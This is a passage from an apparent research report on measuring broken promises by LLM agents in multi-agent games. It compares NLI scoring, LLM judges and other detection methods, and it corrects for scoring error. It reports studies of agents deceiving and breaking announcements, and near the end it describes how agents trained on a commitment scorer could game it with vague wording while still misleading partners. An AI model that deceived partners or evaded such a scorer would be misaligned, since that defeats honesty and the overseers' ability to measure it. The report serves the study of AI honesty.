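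That precision might be lower in text where commitments are rarer. About 28% of the labelled instances were commitments. If the researchers measured precision on a similar mix, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the sentences that weren't commitments. In a set where 5% of sentences are commitments, the same error rates would give a precision of about 45%. Commitments were probably much rarer in the raw email than in the labelled set, since fewer than 6% of the 500,000 raw sentences scored above 0.9.

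A trained classifier also needs thousands of labels, and a new game or style of writing may require more. NLI doesn't need these training labels, but a researcher who has already labelled a thousand messages for validation could use some of them to train a small classifier and compare it with NLI.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can follow a labelling guide, which a standard NLI classifier can't, and it can return more than a score. For example, the detector for empty commitments extracts the promised action, who should perform it, what triggers it and when it should happen. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to sort messages from 24 games into 15 types of communicative act. NLI would need a separate hypothesis for each type, and some types would be hard to express as a statement that follows from the message.

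Evidence on judges' accuracy is mixed and often rests on few examples. Yao and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 40 rounds of negotiation and found a kappa of 0.63 for abandoned commitments. Their published percentages imply that 8 rounds contained an abandoned commitment according to the human labels and 9 according to the judge, with 6 in common. The judge therefore found 6 of the 8, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 41% to 93%.

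The choice of judge model and guide also affects agreement. For rounds in which an agent withdrew from bargaining, kappa was 0.40 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a general guide, but 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.6 and a more specialised one. Because both the model and the guide changed, it's unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

GPT-6.1 Sol's labels are harder to reproduce than scores from a saved NLI model. Its interface did not let Tang and colleagues set the temperature to zero or turn off reasoning. Repeated calls returned identical answers, but nothing guaranteed that they would. The team saved every answer with the prompt version that produced it, so others can repeat the analysis without calling the model again. But they may not be able to label new messages the same way once the provider changes or withdraws the model.

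A judge model may also favour models from its own family. In one part of that study, GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies, and the study keeps those results separate. In M3-BENCH, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the agents' reasoning and was also one of the models under test. Xie and colleagues report that their main conclusions held with other judges, but list judges' preferences and blind spots as a limitation, along with the expense of analysing so much text. An NLI model is not from the same family as any of the agents, though it can still favour a model whose wording resembles its hypotheses.

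### Turning messages into game orders

In some games, software can translate each message into the moves it mentions and compare them with the moves the player makes. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this for Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then submit orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. They tested Cicero, an AI player from Meta that writes its own messages. If a player commits in a message to an order that is missing from their final orders, the software records a broken commitment.

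The difficult part is translating messages into orders. Annotators read 8,878 utterances from earlier games, and 4,412 expressed no intended move. Only 598 contained everything needed to write down an order. Another 3,306 left out details such as which unit would move or where, and 562 were agreements that didn't name what the player had agreed to. The same details are missing when an NLI model scores these messages.

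Training on these annotations raised the translation software's score for matching the annotators' analyses from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100. In a check of about 4,800 messages, the search for broken commitments had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71, so nearly half of the commitments it flagged as broken were false alarms. The software also missed broken alliances, because an alliance is not a single move, and it looked back only one message when matching a reply to a proposal.

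A follow-up study, *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), added Cicero's estimates of how good each position is. For each proposal, it calculated how much the recipient would gain if the sender were honest, how much the recipient would lose if the sender cheated, and how much the sender would gain by cheating. A classifier combined these numbers with the text of the message.

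This study tested whether the method could detect lies, as labeled by the players themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about commitments. Among 1,000 test messages, 80 of them lies, the method caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm (precision 0.950, recall 0.238). Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the software could turn into orders. Correcting the translation of the other 20 by hand raised recall only to 0.300.

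A small LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did badly on the same messages. It flagged 45.5% of them, and 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies, compared with the 8% expected from flagging at random. Much larger judges now exist, so this result is a reason for caution about small judges and about judges that are given a description of a complex game but don't understand it.

### Announcements in a fixed format

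The surest way to avoid misreading messages is to have agents announce their actions in a fixed format. Before Cicero, programs that played Diplomacy commonly negotiated in DAIDE, a formal language with expressions for proposing alliances and moves. In Yao and colleagues' negotiation game, agents talked freely but submitted their final purchases in a structured format, so only their promises needed interpretation.

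A fixed format removes the hints, hedges and half-promises that a study of natural conversation may want to examine. It could also change what agents do, because choosing between "I commit to Option B" and "no commitment" may make an agent think harder about its promise. In one test with copies of Cicero, players who could send only messages about game actions did at least as well as players with full English. However, the type of message hardly affected Cicero's results, so agents that depend more on talking could react differently.

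As a compromise, agents can write freely and add a structured line that names the action they commit to, if any. The line gives the researcher a label for every message and a way to test NLI on the free text. No study seems to have checked whether such a line changes how agents write the rest of the message.

### Choosing a method

The accuracy figures in this table come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't rank the methods.

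| Method | Evidence on accuracy | Cost | Repeatability | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI score | None on commitments to act; AUROC of 82.9 on factual claims | Low, with no training | High with a saved model | How strongly a message supports one stated action |
| Character patterns | Can miss unexpected wording | Lowest | Exact | Whether a phrase is present |
| Trained classifier | Precision 86%, recall 84% on office email | Thousands of labels | High with a saved model | The categories in its training labels |
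| LLM judge | Precision 0.94, recall 0.69 on assistants' replies, but precision 0.14 on chat logs | A charge or computing time for every message | Uncertain if a provider can change the model | Action, time, condition and exceptions |
| Translation into game orders | Precision 0.51, recall 0.71 for broken commitments in Diplomacy | Thousands of annotated utterances for one game | High with saved software | Exact moves, but not alliances |
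| Fixed format | No interpretation needed | Low, if the experiment allows it | Exact | Only the options on offer |

The fixed format is the obvious choice if an experiment doesn't need free conversation. For free text, a capable LLM judge with a detailed guide seems better as the main method, because it can apply exclusions that an NLI model can't be given. NLI is more attractive for very large sets of messages, for studies that must be exactly repeatable, and as a second check using a model unrelated to the agents. These judgments are based on similar tasks, and a direct comparison on promises could overturn them.

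A researcher can run that comparison on the messages already labelled. Only messages where exactly one of the two methods is right help show which is more accurate. Suppose that among 200 messages the judge alone is right on 18 and NLI alone is right on 6. If the methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the judge is probably better. With a split of 12 to 8, that chance is about 50%, and the researcher might as well choose the method that is cheaper or easier to repeat.

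## Using the scores to measure broken promises

Whichever method finds the commitments, a researcher still has to match each one to what the agent did next. In most games, the record of actions lists an agent, a round and a move. If a message scores above the threshold for "I will choose Option B next round", the researcher looks up the sender's move in that round. The promise counts as kept if the move was Option B and as broken if it was anything else. The broken-promise rate is

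broken commitments / commitments that came due.

The researcher leaves a commitment out of both numbers if its condition fails, the partner releases the agent, or the game ends before the agent has to act on it. Repetition can also inflate the count. If an agent writes "I'll choose Option B" three times before one move and then chooses another option, counting messages would record three broken promises instead of one.

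Which move a message refers to can be unclear. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told each agent the move it had already chosen for the current round, asked it for one sentence, and showed that sentence to the opponent at the start of the next round. A pledge could therefore concern the current move or the next one, and it may count as kept under one reading and broken under the other.

### What to divide by

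Suppose agents had 1,200 chances to send a message and sent 1,000. Of those messages, 300 contained a commitment that came due, and the agents broke 30 of those commitments.

| Divide the 30 by | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| All commitments (300) | 10% | How far a partner can rely on a promise once the agent has made it |
| All messages (1,000) | 3% | How often a message turns out to be a broken promise |
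| All chances to send a message (1,200) | 2.5% | How often an agent makes a promise and breaks it, given the chance |

Dividing the number of broken promises by the number of commitments is the best default, because it measures how reliable the agent's promises are. The rate per message falls if an agent adds small talk, even though its promises are no more reliable. The rate per chance shows how much harm broken promises do overall, but it falls if an agent goes quiet, so it can make a silent agent look honest.

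Measuring deception per message or per opportunity can change the size of a finding. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and wrote to each other freely. Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of messages and competing agents in 21.65%. The gap was 0.65 standard deviations per message but 2.22 per opportunity, because the competing agents talked less and hoarded resources instead.

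A researcher can also measure what share of defections followed a promise. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed games in which 42 students talked with GPT-4o agents before each choice to cooperate or defect. Two researchers labelled what the students said they would do, without seeing what they did. Students defected after 27.6% of their statements that they would cooperate, yet 47.6% of all defections came right after such a statement. A partner can use the first figure, the share of promises broken, to judge how much to trust a statement. It would be a mistake to report the second figure as that share, because it is a percentage of defections, not of promises.

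### How scoring errors distort the rate

All these rates assume the scorer found the right messages. Suppose it has a recall of 0.8 and wrongly flags 10% of the messages that aren't commitments. As before, 300 of 1,000 messages are commitments, and agents break 10% of them. Suppose also that the scorer finds kept and broken promises equally well, and that when it wrongly flags a message, the agent does something other than what the hypothesis states half the time, as one might expect in a game with two options if the message had nothing to do with the move.

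| | Messages | Flagged | Flagged, and the agent acted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 300 | 240 | 24 |
| Other messages | 700 | 70 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 310 | 59 |

The measured rate is 59/310, or 19%, almost twice the true 10%. More than half of the apparent broken promises were never promises.

The measured rate is an average of two rates, weighted by precision:

measured rate = P × b + (1 − P) × m

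Here P is the precision (240/310, or 0.77), b is the true broken-promise rate and m is the share of false alarms after which the agent did something else. False alarms pull every agent's measured rate towards m, which is 50% in this example. An agent that never broke a promise would have a measured rate of 11%, and one that broke 80% of its promises would have a measured rate of 73%.

The distortion grows when promises are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 messages were commitments, the same scorer would flag 40 of them along with 95 messages that were not commitments, and the measured rate of broken promises would be about 38%.

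Missed commitments distort the results less in this example. They reduce the number of broken promises found from 30 to 24, but they don't change the rate because the scorer misses kept and broken promises equally often. The rate would change if an agent worded the promises it meant to break more vaguely than the ones it meant to keep.

### What the Rogan-Gladen formula can correct

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for an imperfect test, the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in a few lines. If π is the true share of commitments, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of messages that the scorer flags is

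p = r × π + f × (1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (r − f).

In the example, π = (0.31 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.30, so the formula correctly estimates 300 commitments from the 310 flagged messages.

The uncorrected count of 310 was close to the true 300 only by luck. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the flagged share is too high when the true share is below f / (f + 1 − r) and too low when it is above, where f is the false alarm rate and r is the recall. That threshold is one third here. The true share of 30% is just below it, so the 70 false alarms nearly cancel the 60 misses.

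Correcting the number of commitments doesn't correct the broken-promise rate. The formula estimates how many messages are commitments, but it doesn't identify which ones or use any information about what the agents did. Dividing the 59 apparent broken promises by the corrected count of 300 commitments gives 20%, which is slightly further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

A better correction also uses the record of actions. Suppose that agents acted otherwise after half of all 700 other messages, not just half of the false alarms. Together with the 30 broken promises, that makes 380 messages followed by a different action, and the scorer flagged 59 of them. Applying the formula to this group alone gives

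(59 − 0.1 × 380) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 21 / 0.7 = 30

broken promises, and 30/300 is the true 10%.

This calculation works only if the scorer's error rates are the same whether or not the agent later acts otherwise. Edwards and colleagues warn that groups with different error rates need separate estimates. If recall were 0.8 for kept promises but 0.5 for broken ones, the scorer would flag only 15 of the 30 broken promises, and the calculation would give a rate of about 6%.

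Hand-checking is simpler when there are few enough flagged messages to read. A researcher who reads all 310 finds 240 commitments, 24 of them broken, for a rate of 10%. Reading only the 59 suspicious cases gives a rate that is too low, 24/310 or about 8%, because it removes false alarms from the numerator but not from the denominator.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the researcher has to estimate recall and the false-positive rate from labelled messages. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance that Lee and colleagues give for the corrected share is

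[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where n is the number of scored messages, m₁ the number of labelled commitments and m₀ the number of other labelled messages. With 1,000 scored messages and 200 labels, 60 of them commitments, the 95% interval for the 300 commitments runs from about 220 to 380.

The correction can be nearly useless when the thing counted is rare. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women. It lowers the raw rate of 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV. If promises are rare, it therefore helps to label plenty of messages that aren't promises.

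Sometimes the formula gives no usable answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an automatic judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with AI agents that handled transactions, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flagged cases, the corrected share is zero or negative whatever the error rates. The study also had recall figures only for patterns of defects, while the formula required recall for single turns. Similarly, a recall figure for whole games can't be used to correct a count of messages.

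### How a false ranking arises

A good average error rate is not enough for a study that compares models. In the next example, each model sends 1,000 messages, 300 of which are commitments, and the scorer's recall is 0.8 for both. Model A often writes proposals and conditional offers that the scorer mistakes for promises, while Model B rarely does.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True broken-promise rate | 10% | 15% |
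| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flagged messages | 310 | 254 |
| Flagged, and the model acted otherwise | 59 | 43 |
| Measured broken-promise rate | 19% | 17% |

Model A is more honest but is ranked as less honest. Scoring more messages would not correct this ranking and would only make it look more certain.

Correcting both models with error rates measured on Model A makes matters worse, because the calculation is right for Model A but subtracts far too many false alarms from Model B. Model B then appears to have made 220 commitments and broken about 5, a rate of 2%.

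*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same kind of reversal with real data. The task was marking answers to biology questions as right or wrong, so it is indirect evidence about promises. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels of one LLM judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with the same error rates for both models increased that apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

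The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The formula divides by this score, so a small value magnifies every error.

Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from each model's human labels and relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's quality for each model and weakening the claim if that quality is low or differs between models.

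### How recent experiments identified commitments

Four recent experiments differ in how much they had to interpret the agents' words.

| Experiment | How it identified what the agent said it would do | Main result | Text scorer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | The experimenters assigned an action | Different action in 56.6% of scenarios | No |
| *When Agents Lie* | The agent named an action | Different action in 0% to 98.6% of cases, depending on model and game | No |
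| *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* | Text patterns matched free sentences | Deceptive agents broke 84% of cooperative signals | Yes, in place of the patterns |
| *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* | Agents wrote free-form messages | Deception in 19% to 29% of messages, depending on the agents' goals | Yes, or another way of classifying text |

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues told each model what it had "publicly announced", along with the other players' announcements, and asked for its real choice. The comparison is fair because every model faced the same situations. But the models had not made the announcements themselves, so the experiment measures willingness to depart from an assigned announcement. The departure rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

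The study also found that models deviated, on average, 72.9% of the time when they could gain by deviating without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would make the group worse off. Each rate counts only the situations in which the game made that kind of deviation possible, so the denominators differ from those used earlier.

The agents in *When Agents Lie* chose their own announcements. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play ten rounds of six games in groups of five, and recorded about 126,000 individual decisions. In groups of identical models, no model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every announcement in a game where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, but broke 61.9% in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss.

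In games where agents choose a number from 0 to 5, any difference between the announced and chosen numbers counts as a broken promise, so an agent that announces five tokens and gives four is treated like one that gives none. The rates of broken promises changed over time. In the Diner's Dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second, so a one-round experiment and a ten-round experiment could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

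Tirapongprasert and colleagues let agents, all running on Gemma 3 12B, write freely. Besides counting broken signals, they calculated the mutual information between an agent's message and its next move. This measures, in bits, how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the move:

I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) × log₂[p(m, a) / (p(m) × p(a))]

The sum covers every combination of a message type m and a move a. With two possible moves, the maximum is 1 bit, and 0 means that the message does not help predict the move. The researchers used a version that accounts for the previous round's actions. The result was 0.50 bits for benevolent agents, 0.49 for neutral ones and 0.02 for deceptive ones.

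They interpret mutual information near zero as lying, which fits their data but doesn't hold in general. Suppose an agent pledges to cooperate in half of its messages, then cooperates after 90% of the pledges and 10% of the other messages. The mutual information between its messages and moves is about 0.53 bits. If the agent instead cooperates after 10% of the pledges and 90% of the other messages, it breaks nine promises in ten, but the mutual information is still about 0.53 bits. An agent that always promises to cooperate and always does so has a mutual information of zero, because its messages and moves never vary.

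Mutual information measures how informative messages are, so a study of honesty also needs the broken-promise rate. A researcher could calculate both from entailment scores. For mutual information, the researcher can sort the scores into a few bins instead of choosing a single threshold to separate promises from other messages.

A text scorer would be most useful in a setting like that of *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, where the prompts did not mention deception or strategy. It would still miss much of the deception the study found. Some of that deception was fabrication, which need not involve a promise. In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents had planned to deceive, they sent no deceptive message and misled others by withholding information.

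The hypothesis also has to match the kind of statement. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' declared intentions with their next actions in a game where they could attack each other. Agents broke 44% of declarations when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when the rules did. These totals include bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and held back. A bluff breaks a threat rather than a promise, because nobody wants to be attacked. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. A scorer using the hypothesis "I will attack next turn" would count those declarations as true, because the agents did attack.

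### What a mismatch does and doesn't show

When an agent writes "I'll cooperate" and then defects, the record shows only that its action didn't match its words. If the message was a promise, the agent broke it, and its partner may have lost out. At least four explanations for the mismatch fit the same record.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | The agent already planned to defect when it wrote | A private plan to say one thing and do another |
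| Change of mind | The agent planned to cooperate and then reconsidered | A private plan that matches the message but not the move |
| Confusion | The agent misunderstood the payoffs or the options | Wrong answers to questions about the rules |
| Inability | The agent tried to cooperate and something prevented it | A log showing an error or a blocked action |

An agent may also appear to break a promise because it is confused or unable to keep it. Some agents in the apology experiment called the defecting option cooperation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues reversed 10% of moves at random, so even an agent that always meant to keep its word would sometimes appear to break it.

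*When Agents Lie* shows how much agents' private plans can add to a measure of broken promises. Before announcing anything, each agent wrote down what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. Shi and colleagues could then separate planned breaks, in which the announcement already differed from the plan, from impulsive ones, in which the agent announced its plan truthfully but later did something else. Two results with similar totals had almost opposite proportions of planned and impulsive breaks.

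| Model and game | Announcements broken | Planned | Impulsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 26.7% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 1.3% | 27.9% |

Given the models' plans, most of Claude's broken promises look like deceit, and most of GPT-5.2's look like reactions to what the other players announced. The two models would have looked about equally untrustworthy from their messages and actions alone.

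Even a planned mismatch between announcement and action is not always a betrayal. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, nearly always by plan. It announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which lowered everybody's bill. Each diner earned 3 points when all five ordered the cheap dish, compared with 2 when all ordered the expensive one. The announcements were false, but the other diners had no reason to complain, and announcing the expensive dish was hardly a promise to them.

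Private plans are limited evidence because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a plan is more text from the model and may not reflect what produced the action. Their planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* left out such prompts and found that among agents with aligned goals, rounds of impulsive deception outnumbered planned ones by about four to one. Among competing agents, the reverse was true.

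Other private text, such as an agent's reasoning, may not show whether it meant to break a promise. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in deceptive agents' private reasoning to tell planned betrayals from accidents, and it did no better than guessing. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a language model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the models tested, the majority of this reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Because a model can break a promise without mentioning it, reasoning that doesn't mention the break is weak evidence that the model did not intend to break the promise.

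Changing the situation is another way to separate the explanations. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models choose between two options and then write a free-form message to the other player. Because each model had already chosen, a false message couldn't result from a later change of mind. A language model and a person who didn't know the experimental condition both labelled which option each message named, and a second person settled most of their disagreements. Messages that named neither option never counted as false.

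For 11 of the 18 models, false messages were significantly more common in the main game, where a player could gain by misleading the other, than in a game with no points at stake. For 11 models, they were also more common when the message arrived before the other player chose than when it arrived too late to matter. Confusion alone wouldn't easily explain why a model misreports its choice more often when doing so can help it. A reminder that lying is wrong reduced false messages in eight models. The evidence is weaker for the other models. After correction for multiple comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained significant in only four of the 18.

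An entailment score could replace the human labels in an experiment like this, but the evidence about motive would still come from the payoffs and the timing.

### Using the score as a training reward

A researcher who can measure broken promises automatically may want to train agents to break fewer. The nearest precedent comes from summarisation. Roit and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a model when an NLI classifier found that the article entailed its summary. Human raters judged the resulting summaries more faithful to the articles. But writing less informative summaries or copying more of the article can also increase the reward, so the researchers had to weigh these drawbacks against the gain in accuracy.

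Later work on reward hacking describes the general problem that a model trained against an automatic score can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The score then keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

No study seems to have trained agents on commitment scores, but the scorer's known errors suggest what they might learn. If the reward is a high entailment score for "I will cooperate", an agent can earn it by repeating that sentence, even if it never cooperates. Penalizing the agent for acting against a high-scoring message is better, because it can avoid the penalty by keeping its promises. But it can also avoid the penalty by making no promises, or by wording them so that they score low. Suppose the agent in the earlier example replaced the 30 promises it was going to break with low-scoring hints such as "Cooperation sounds good to me". Its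 measured rate of broken promises would fall from 19% to about 12%, and the remaining 12% would all be false alarms, but it could mislead its partners as often as before.

It is therefore safer to judge the trained agents by a method not used in training, such as fresh human labels. The researcher should also track how often agents make commitments. If the broken-promise rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of opportunities in which they commit falls from 25% to 5%, the agents may mainly have learned to avoid promises that the scorer can detect.
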